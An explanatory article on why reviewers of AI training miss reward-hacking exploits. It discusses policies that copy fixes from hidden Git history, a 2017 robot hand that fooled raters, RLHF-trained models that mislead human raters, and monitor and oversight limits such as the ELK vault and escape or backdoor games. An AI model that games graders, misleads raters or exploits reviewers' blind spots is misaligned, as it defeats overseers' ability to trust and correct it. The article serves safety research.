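# When reviewers of AI training cannot recognize an exploit they are looking at

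## How training environments and labels are reviewed, and what it means to miss an exploit

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to teach language models to repair software, work through spreadsheets and operate websites. The model being trained is called the *policy*. A *training environment* consists of a task, the tools and files the policy may use, and the grader. The grader can be a set of automated tests, a fixed rule or another AI model. An AI model that grades or reviews is called a *judge*.

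Graders sometimes give high scores to work that doesn't do what the task intended. An *exploit* is a way of getting such a score, and *reward hacking* is the use of one. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a model converging during training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Developers therefore use *reviewers*, both people and AI models, to inspect environments, labels and *transcripts* (records of what a policy did on a task). A *recognition failure* occurs when a reviewer examines enough evidence to expose an exploit but still passes the work.

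### How a score changes the policy

Current methods compare several attempts at the same task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a run with 16 attempts per task. On its coding tasks, an attempt gets a reward R of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The update starts from the attempt's *advantage*, which is R minus the average reward of the group. If four of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the behaviour in the passing attempts more likely and the behaviour in the failing attempts less likely.

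The tests alone don't show how an attempt passed, so if one of the four copied its answer from somewhere, it gets the same 0.75 advantage as the other three. If the copying attempt is the only one to pass, as can happen on a hard task, the average falls to about 0.06 and its advantage rises to about 0.94. Exploits can also make up a much larger share of the rewarded work than of the work as a whole. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training with a mixture of tasks, reports an early run in which the policy copied exposed reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

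### One coding task, from bug report to trained policy

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team turns past bug fixes in open-source programs into training tasks. Suppose a user reported a bug, and a volunteer fixed it and added tests. The team splits the volunteer's contribution into the buggy version of the program, the fix and the tests. An AI agent then builds a container (an isolated environment for running the program) and a script that must distinguish the buggy version from the fixed one. The model being trained gets the buggy version and a description of the problem, and the script grades its patch.

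The first review happens before training. Qwen's environment-building agents took shortcuts, so the team filters out checking scripts that do not check anything, and a quality-assurance agent removes ambiguous tasks, inconsistent environments and tests that do not match the description. Task buyers also consider difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed people across the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, and several said they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that nobody ever solves may be impossible. This filter is sensible, but the one success in 64 may come from an attempt that found the answer in the environment instead of solving the task.

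Xiaomi goes further and runs a "hack agent" on the prepared environments. The team shows the agent known exploits, has it search for new ones, cleans up what it finds, and repeats the process until the agent can no longer exploit any of the environments. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that its clean-up procedures did not cover.

Labels, which record the right answer or the better of two answers, also need review. For the old bug, the volunteer's tests serve as the label. For other coding tasks, the Qwen team has models write candidate tests and keeps those on which independently generated solutions agree most. This saves human labour but would let through any mistake that most of the solutions share. For conversational answers, a judge compares candidates in pairs against a checklist of accuracy, usefulness and style.

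Once training starts, there are transcripts to review. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examines every patch that passed the tests, together with the checking code, and cancels the reward if it finds a hack. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes a combination of fixed rules and a judge that follows a written rubric. The developers drop confirmed cases from training and can send suspicious ones for further review. Xiaomi's grader compares all the attempts at a task side by side and can run its own tests.

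This later reading is still useful when environments have been reviewed before training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before launch, but says that "the real test came during training", when they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

Reviewers also read transcripts after training, when the finished model is tested on public benchmarks. Jain's post for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an AI auditor that read 731 such transcripts and found that in most of them the model had looked up the known fix.

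### Who reviews, and with what time, skill and money

Barber and Denain heard from eighteen people, nine in calls and nine in writing, who worked at start-ups that build environments, at large laboratories and at smaller, newer ones. Tasks come from the start-ups, from older data-labelling firms such as Surge, Mercor and Turing, and from the laboratories' own staff, who have recently taken on more of the work. Customers pay the labelling firms partly for quality assurance, although one founder thought the firms' main attraction was having enough people to staff a project quickly.

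Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and in rare cases one can cost $20,000. That has to cover inventing, building and checking the task. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in the field, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training.

The interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and several said quality control holds the business back. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. A researcher at a smaller laboratory asked how anyone can be sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". If they are, a check that the customer believes is human has the language model's blind spots. Skill is also uneven. One founder rated domain knowledge and prompting experience above machine-learning skill for people who write tasks. That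 seems right for making an accounting task realistic, but a good accountant has no particular reason to know how a policy might misuse a container.

These are the impressions of 18 insiders, many of whom sell the product. The interviews include no figures for reviewers' wages or time per review, so we can only guess how hurried a typical check is. Some reviews are better resourced. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited maintainers of software projects to judge AI-written patches, paid them by the hour and added a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. That is close to the best human review money can buy, but it is impractical for a whole training run. Xiaomi's run used 1,568 tasks at a time with 16 attempts each, which produced about 25,000 transcripts for each update of the model, so AI models have to do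 nearly all of the reading.

### Four reasons why an exploit passes

The old bug has a weakness as a training task because somebody has already fixed it. Git, the program that stores the history of most open-source software, keeps a project as a series of snapshots called commits. To build the environment, a developer usually copies the entire project and resets it to the commit before the fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that resetting only moves a pointer. The later commits stay in storage until a separate clean-up removes them, and one of them contains the fix. A policy that is stuck can find that commit, copy the change and pass every test.

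The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows a model learning to look at future commits when its developers trained it in environments they had not cleaned. *Avalon-M1* reports that SWE-Gym, an openly available set of environments, exposed the fix through future commits.

Suppose the policy copies the fix from the later history and keeps its reward. Perhaps nobody read the transcript, because the tests passed and it was one of 25,000. A partial check can also miss the copying. The MiMo-V2-Flash team measured this peeking by counting a set of keywords in the transcripts, and that count misses a policy that reaches the later history by a route not on the list.

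Perhaps somebody did look, but at a record without the evidence in it. In a post by SWE-bench (2025), the team behind a widely used coding benchmark, the writer describes a script that searches for suspicious results by comparing submitted patches with the original human fix. A final patch does not show where it came from. A policy that copies the fix and rewrites it a little will not match, while an honest policy can match exactly if the bug has only one natural repair. A judge with only the patch and the checking code, which is what the Beam report describes, is in a similar position. It can catch a patch that games the tests, but a correct fix copied from history looks like a correct fix. (Beam's developers dealt with the copying separately, by removing the later history.)

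Suppose the reviewer instead has the whole transcript, which shows the policy going below the named branches into Git's raw storage and recovering a commit that nothing points to any longer. Gui notes that this takes specialised knowledge. A reviewer who knows only everyday Git may see this evidence, mistake it for obscure housekeeping before a good patch, and approve the work.

The risk of missing an exploit grows as the policy improves. The Qwen team had taken the standard precautions against leaks from later history, but late in training the policy still found new ways to reach the answer. The team noticed them and believed no one had reported them before. But the policy's transcripts had also grown from about 50 steps on average to 130, so a reviewer had more to read just as the unfamiliar methods began to appear.

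A reviewer can also follow every step and see nothing wrong. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* includes a transcript in which the model writes that it will search the project's history for related changes that could serve as "a reference implementation". It then finds recent commits that address exactly its problem. Programmers routinely consult project history, so a reviewer who programs might well consider this good practice.

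Specialists also draw the line in different places. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists using local history to reconstruct a future fix among its shortcut behaviours. Gui counts a routine look through the full history as honest work, even if it turns up later commits, but counts a deliberate search for the fix as cheating of the lowest of three severities. Jain points out that some evaluations are meant to measure how well a model uses everything around a codebase, so broad access may be part of the task. Whether an action counts as cheating can also vary by task. Gui puts searching a machine's installed packages in the most serious category, but considers it ordinary engineering on one task involving a build system failure. Reviewers therefore cannot judge from the transcript alone and also need a statement of what the task was for.

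A miss is a recognition failure only if the reviewer did not understand the evidence, or understood it but did not see it as cheating. Misses caused by an unread transcript or an incomplete record are coverage failures, which a developer can fix with more reading and better logs. Giving the same reviewer more transcripts does not help if that reviewer mistakes an exploit for housekeeping. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in practice, as when a reviewer opens a 130-step transcript but spends only half a minute on it.

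A reviewer who treats every glance at the history as cheating will never pass this exploit, but will also flag a lot of honest work. Assessing a reviewer therefore requires two rates. The *wrong-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong or exploiting outputs that the reviewer passes (called the false-positive rate in papers on judges), and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest outputs that the reviewer flags as exploits.

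### The robot hand of 2017

Reviewers were approving exploits well before language models wrote software. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true score. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward.

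The contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per answer on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the simulated robot tasks, and with 900 it taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, which are hard to specify in a formula.

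OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human raters to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

This miss was partly a missing record, since a flat picture from one angle shows little depth, and the fix was to add more evidence to the picture. But the raters also mistook what they saw for a grasp. OpenAI drew the more general lesson that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

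Raters could press a button for "can't tell", but the instructions for the Atari games were to use it as little as possible unless they were truly confused, and a person whom a clip has fooled does not feel confused. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but this does not help when a clip fools raters. Random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, whereas raters repeatedly choose a hand that looks right from the only camera, and the reward predictor learns that this is what people want.

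### Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong supervision

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a more capable system. The overseer might get an AI assistant that points out flaws, listen to two AI systems argue opposite sides, or split a large piece of work into parts small enough to check. Discussions of these methods often concern future systems whose work no human expert could follow, but a reviewer of training environments can face a smaller version of the problem today. The *capability gap* is the difference in relevant skill between policy and reviewer. It may favour the reviewer at the start of a run and then narrow or reverse, because training improves only the policy. The reviewer still has advantages that the overseer of a novel project would lack: the original fix is on file, there are 15 other attempts to compare, and an auditor can examine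 the environment in detail without hurry. A less skilled reviewer may therefore still catch a more skilled policy, though experiments are needed to show how often.

*Weak-to-strong supervision* means training a more capable model on labels or rewards from a less capable one. Researchers study it by having a small model label data for a larger one, and it is an open question whether the larger model learns the intended task or reproduces its teacher's mistakes. Reviewers of training data face this problem because their verdicts affect what the model learns. If a reviewer passes a copied fix, the reward stands and the policy becomes more likely to copy the next one. Such mistakes are also hard for the team itself to detect. Xiaomi cancels the reward of every confirmed hack, and *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the final run. The Qwen team inspected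 transcripts by hand after blocking the new routes and concluded that reward hacking was effectively gone. Both teams may well be right, but an exploit that their reviewers did not recognise would have kept its reward and gone uncounted.

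## Theory: what limits a reviewer's ability to detect an exploit

If unrecognised exploits keep their reward, a sufficiently capable policy will plausibly end up with exploits its reviewer cannot recognise. This argument depends on several premises, each of which can fail.

### The argument and its premises

Training pushes a policy toward exploits that the reviewer misses only if the reviewer's verdict affects the reward. Someone who reads transcripts only for a monthly summary puts no pressure on the policy. The reviewer's mistakes also have to be systematic, as they were with the robot hand. If a reviewer misses a random tenth of all exploits, those misses don't push the policy toward any particular exploit.

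The policy must then come across an exploit of the kind the reviewer misses. It can do so without any wish to deceive, because with thousands of attempts per update, one that happens to work can be enough to start the process. Skill also matters, since a policy that understands Git's raw storage can reach commits that a weaker policy would never find.

For training to favor cheating, attempts that cheat must also pass more often than honest ones, since both earn the same reward when they pass. If all 16 attempts at a task solve it honestly, every advantage is zero and those attempts don't change the policy. Training is most likely to favor cheating on tasks the policy can rarely solve honestly.

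Finally, the reviewer must stay behind. A developer who spots a new trick can rewrite the rubric, hire a specialist or switch to a newer judge, and if the reviewer improves as fast as the policy, the argument fails. (Training experiments that vary the capability gap test this premise.)

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a paper on making rewards reliable, counts a verifier as good only if a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. It claims that human raters, learned reward models and AI judges all fail this test under enough optimisation pressure. Its evidence is a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a learned reward model's score kept rising during optimisation while the true reward peaked and then fell.

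An imperfect grader can still be useful, though. The same paper simulates choosing the best of N candidates using a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. At N = 4,096, this gives about half the improvement of a perfect score. True quality never falls as N grows, because the errors in the simulation are ordinary noise. The decline that Gao and colleagues found presumably requires errors that get worse in the regions that optimisation moves towards.

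The exploits that get past a reviewer are disproportionately the kinds the reviewer is bad at recognizing. Suppose a batch of attempts contains 50 exploits. Forty are of a familiar kind that the reviewer catches 95% of the time, and ten are of an obscure kind that the reviewer catches 10% of the time. The reviewer flags 38 of the familiar exploits and one of the obscure ones. That leaves two familiar exploits and nine obscure ones, so the obscure kind makes up a fifth of all the exploits but about four-fifths of those that earn a reward.

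If the next batch's 50 exploits came in the same proportions as these survivors, the reviewer would flag about 13 of them, and five or six in the batch after that. Once all 50 are obscure, the reviewer flags 5. The policy still cheats as much as it did at the start, but the number of flags has fallen by 87%. A team that sees only the flags cannot distinguish this from a real drop in cheating, because the reviewer would also have flagged about five if the original mix had stayed the same and the number of exploits had fallen to six or seven.

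The calculation assumes that the total stays at 50. Cancelling the reward for familiar exploits could also push the policy towards honest work, which would reduce both the flags and the cheating.

### When checking is easier than inventing

The main objection is that recognising a flaw is often easier than inventing one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei points out that a sudoku takes many tries to solve but is trivial to check, and that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. If exploits are like this, a reviewer can be much weaker than the policy and still catch them.

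The website is a less reassuring example than the sudoku. Checking a sudoku covers every rule of the puzzle, but a visitor to a website can see only that the photos load, not whether the site stores passwords safely.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 experiments with human preferences, makes a more careful version of the claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He grants that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but argues that they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second model has pointed to it. This helps reviewers only if something points them to the suspected flaw.

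A model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking the results of long tasks, gives four reasons. Comparing several attempts reveals disagreements that a single attempt would not. A checker looking at finished work can focus on one claim at a time. It can look up a source or redo a calculation to test that claim. It can also use checks that people wrote or that earlier failures suggested. Reviewers of training data can have all of these advantages. However, comparing attempts reveals little if they all contain the same copied fix, and a list of past failures won't include a new one.

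Checking something is also not always easier than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) limits the easy cases to false claims that break a definite standard, such as syntax, arithmetic, a formal specification or cited evidence. Some everyday checking looks easy only because nobody expects it to be complete. A referee can review a paper in an afternoon because a missed error is usually forgivable. But a reviewer of AI training has to cover every gap, because the policy can exploit a single one that works repeatedly.

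A reviewer that rejected everything too obscure to follow would raise false alarms, especially on the hardest tasks, where honest work is often obscure too.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions, and measured each model's skill by its pass rate as a solver. In any pairing, either the solver or the checker could be the more skilled model. Checkers rejected fewer of the wrong answers when the answers came from stronger models. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved steadily with the checker's skill. On easy problems extra skill made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a threshold.

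Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from 200 AI solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. When it checked whole solutions, its *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions) was 78%, where guessing would score 50%. So it could often judge proofs that it could not write. Weaker checkers approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1's reported averages imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 14% of incorrect ones.

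A stronger checker is not always better. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares how well a second model's reaction separates right answers from wrong ones as the capability gap between the two models varies. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the size of the gap made no detectable difference, and pairs of same-size models from different families did best. But on TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions, a stronger second model helped.

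All three studies used mistakes that the models happened to make. Nobody had trained the solvers against these checkers, so the results probably overstate how well a reviewer would do late in a training run. The objection is most convincing when an exploit breaks a definite rule and the reviewer knows to test that rule, or when someone has already pointed out the suspicious step. It is much weaker when the reviewer must search a long record for an unspecified flaw after training has favoured the flaws this reviewer misses.

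### An upper limit for any reviewer

How well a reviewer can do also depends on the record. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives a limit that applies however capable the reviewer is. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of records from honest work and P₁ the distribution of records from violations. A reviewer approves some set of records, A, and flags the rest. The reviewer is therefore right about a share P₀(A) of the honest records and a share 1 − P₁(A) of the violating ones. Balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of the two:

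BA = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

The *total variation distance*, TV, is by definition the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any choice of A. It follows that

BA ≤ ½ + ½TV

A reviewer's wrong-acceptance rate and false-alarm rate must add up to at least 1 − TV. TV is 0 when honest and violating records have the same distribution, so no reviewer can do better than chance, and 1 when they never overlap, so a perfect reviewer is possible. The best reviewer approves exactly those records that are more probable under honest work than under a violation. Randomizing decisions doesn't help, because it only averages the results of reviewers who don't randomize. The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges, and the new part is using it to measure how far a particular monitor falls short of the best possible reviewer.

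Suppose a judge sees only the final patch. 30% of copied patches contain something that no honest patch would, such as a call to a function that did not exist yet, and the other 70% look exactly like honest patches. The total variation distance between copied and honest patches is then 0.3, so the judge's balanced accuracy cannot exceed 65%.

Most reviewers do worse than the limit, and Xu splits the whole shortfall from 100% into three parts. Let H be the class of reviewers with a certain stock of knowledge, and let TV_H be the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) for the sets of records that such reviewers can pick out. Then

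1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − BA)

The term in the first bracket is *irreducible* because the record lacks the evidence. The middle term, *knowledge*, covers evidence in the record that this class of reviewer cannot interpret. The last term, *utilisation*, covers evidence that the reviewer could have interpreted but did not use.

Suppose the judge gets the full transcript and TV rises to 0.9. A reviewer with only everyday knowledge of Git can use a difference of at most 0.5, and this reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 65%. The 35-point shortfall consists of 5 irreducible points, 20 of knowledge and 10 of utilisation. Better logs can recover only the 5 irreducible points. A Git specialist could recover the 20, and a clearer checklist or more time might recover the 10. Recognition failures count towards the knowledge and utilisation terms, while an incomplete record adds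 to the irreducible term.

The formula requires an agreed line between honest and violating work, so it can't be used to decide whether searching a project's history is cheating. It also treats P₁ as fixed, but training changes what the policy does. If the policy shifts towards exploits that only a specialist would recognise, TV_H falls for ordinary reviewers.

### Nine models and a misplaced blood group

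To test monitors against the limit, Xu simulated records with a known TV from a service that several customers share. A user asks for a personal detail, the assistant states a value, and a monitor decides whether the value might have leaked from another customer's data. There are 40 types of detail, each with four interchangeable values. When a coin toss decides which of two values belongs to the user, a leaked value looks exactly like a correct one and TV is 0. To make some leaks visible, Xu drew leaked values from the wrong type of detail, so that a user who asks for a delivery address gets the blood group O+. TV equals the share of leaked values drawn this way.

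With no mismatches, all nine models necessarily performed at chance. When every leak was a mismatch, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Adding one instruction, to check whether the value was of the right kind for the requested detail, raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8% among the seven models tested both ways. With no mismatches, the same instruction made no difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), so it had not given away the answers in some other way.

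Utilisation therefore explained most of the shortfall. Xu also detected no ordering by capability across the nine models (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), though a sample this small would reveal only a large effect. The paper's title attributes the gap to something other than capability, which goes a bit far because 16.2 points remained after the instruction and capability may explain some of them. The original prompt asked only whether the session was safe to release, so part of the improvement may come from telling the models what the task was.

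It is encouraging for reviewers of training data that a single sentence recovered so much. But a developer can write such a sentence only for an exploit that someone has already recognised, because the sentence has to name the exploit.

In further experiments, all nine models were given a second run of the same request, with a different customer's data in the background. If the value changes between runs, it came from the other customer. The models averaged 90.0% with both runs and an explicit rule for comparing them, and 65.8% with both runs but no rule. When they had the rule but had to imagine the second run, they scored 50.4%. Among the seven models whose guesses Xu recorded, the imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time.

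The rule also had to specify the right thing to compare. A rule that compared the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in details the assistant mentioned in passing. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of leaks in such details but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions.

The result most relevant to recognition failure was accidental. In an early version of the benchmark, Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two leading AI judges, given the data, certified all 40 types of detail as sound. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Repairing the flaw overturned three of the paper's findings.

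The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by the standards of late 2026. The task was detecting data leaks, not reward hacking, and no policy was learning to get past the monitors. The figures show that a reviewer can fail to use evidence it can see, but they are not an estimate of how often today's judges miss exploits.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case where the evidence is missing from the record. An AI system operates a vault full of machinery to protect a diamond. It searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Such a sequence might stop a thief, or it might let the thief take the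 diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it.

If the two videos are identical, TV is 0 and an expert can't tell them apart any better than a novice can. The obvious response, as with the 2017 robot hand, is to improve the view by adding cameras or watching more closely. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats the new sensors too.

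They propose asking the system itself. To predict the video correctly, it must in some sense represent that someone has tampered with the camera. So the developer adds a part to the model, called a *reporter*, and trains it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two kinds of reporter would fit this training data equally well. A *direct translator* reports what the system represents as true, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when the answer matters. If people have mislabelled some of the training cases, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

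The Alignment Research Center, which did this work, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family would reward a reporter for giving different answers about worlds that look the same on camera, but a reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

These worst-case arguments do not estimate how likely a human simulator is in practice. Most training environments are also easier to inspect than the vault because they are software. A developer can log every file the policy opens, rerun the task or remove the later Git history. If a judge sees only a patch, the TV may be close to 0, but the developer can usually raise it. Raising it is harder when the task involves websites, people or physical equipment that the developer doesn't control.

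### Skill ratings and chains of overseers

If the record does contain evidence, the question becomes how far behind an overseer can be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between a *Guard* and a *Houdini*, who tries to evade it. They use Elo ratings, the system that chess players use to compare strength. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

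p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings this is 50%, and a Guard who is 400 points behind in the game wins about 9% of the time.

The ratings in each game depend on general skill, which Engels and colleagues measure by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, the game rating rises in a straight line with general skill between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a player is too weak to benefit from small improvements, and on the upper one, the player has mastered the game and further skill adds nothing. Guards and Houdinis have separate lines, so extra skill can help one role more than the other.

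The slopes differed a lot between the four games. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers and a third judged. More general skill made models better judges but did not make debaters better at misleading them. In a game about hidden flaws in code, more general skill helped attackers more than Guards, because stronger attackers more often produced a working backdoor. The backdoors that worked were no harder to detect.

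A developer could also use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each check spans a smaller gap in skill, but every check must succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first Guard in general skill and both lines have a slope of 1. If Guard and Houdini are evenly matched at equal general skill, one direct check succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6% of the time. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points at equal general skill, a direct check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two about 58%. Chains therefore help when the task already favours the overseer.

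For a gap of 400 points in general skill, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% in debate, little better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. They estimate 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a company. All four figures assume the best number of links and extend the fitted lines without plateaus. The models in the study were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena, so the study did not observe a gap of 400.

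The games also leave out much of what happens in training. The Houdinis followed instructions to evade the Guard and did not learn from its earlier verdicts. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The code game counted only programs with a backdoor, so a Guard that flagged every program would have won every time, but a real reviewer has to let honest work through. More fundamentally, a single rating averages over kinds of exploit. The reviewer in the example of 50 exploits catches 78% of the original mix and 10% of the final one with no loss of skill.

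### Several reviewers with the same blind spot

Another remedy is to have several reviewers check the same work. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of exploits, and one flag is enough to catch an exploit. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss an exploit with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that one exploit in ten is invisible to all three reviewers. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, so each must miss about 22% of the visible ones. All three miss a visible exploit only about 1.1% of the time, but they always miss the invisible ones. Together they miss about 11% of all exploits, four times as many as they would if their misses were independent. Ten such reviewers would still miss 10%, whereas ten independent reviewers would miss fewer than one in 100,000.

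Each reviewer's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem of them missing the same exploits. For AI judges, how often this happens depends on how similar the models' errors are.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* models this situation with a shared blind spot, the probability that the group flags an error outside that blind spot, and the probability that a flag leads to a correction. If the developer fails to act on one flag in ten, the share of exploits that keep their reward rises from 11% to about 20%.

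## Experiments with human reviewers

To measure how often people approve wrong work from a policy trained to win their approval, researchers have to train such a policy, ask people to judge its outputs, and compare those judgments with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for reading questions and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the robot hand of 2017. Researchers now usually call its reward predictor a reward model.

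The policies were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which were small even in 2024 and are far behind what companies train in late 2026. The results are therefore out of date as a measure of how well AI models can mislead people. The comparison is still useful because it shows how training the policies affected the accuracy of one pool of raters.

### Two tasks and three rewards

Each reading question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program for a competition-style problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

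Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy with two rewards. The task-specific reward came from a model that imitated how people with no time limit judged answers and arguments. The general reward came from a model trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena users.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The policy therefore got a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise. This rule agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), but the programming policy never trained on the human verdicts themselves.

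For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a trial round that removed inaccurate raters, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Raters had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run and test with their own inputs. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training, they never saw the same question twice, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

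Raters gave each output a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The *error rate* is the share of verdicts that disagreed with the known answer. Wen and colleagues calculated the wrong-acceptance rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the change in this rate can't come from a different mix of questions. Unsure raters don't inflate it either, because a 50% rating counted as disapproval.

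| Task and reward | Error rate, before and after | Wrong-acceptance rate, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up doing worse on reading questions than if they had tossed a coin. They also became surer of their mistakes. After training, they gave more of the wrong reading answers a 100% chance of being right. With wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the raters knew that the problems were hard. (The payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%, so these figures are not true probabilities.)

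About three-quarters of the reading raters and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained policy's work, so a few gullible raters could not have produced this result. With only ten programmers, though, the statistical evidence for that group is thin (p = 0.049). The programmers put at least as much effort into the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

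### The cinema queue

In one of the programming problems, people are queuing for a film. Each holds a single 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note, a ticket costs 25 roubles, and the clerk starts with no change. The program has to work out whether the clerk can serve everyone in order. Before training, the policy wrote a program that could look back past the start of the queue, and the rater spotted the mistake by reading the code. After training, its program had no such obvious flaw. It passed all five tests the rater wrote, and the rater approved it.

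The program was still wrong. Someone who pays with 100 roubles needs 75 in change, so the clerk must have the right notes in the till. The program counts the 25-rouble notes, but it checks what the last one or two people paid with instead of counting the 50s. In a short queue, those people's notes are most of what is in the till, which is probably why five hand-written tests didn't expose the error. On another problem, a rater was 100% confident in a wrong program that passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

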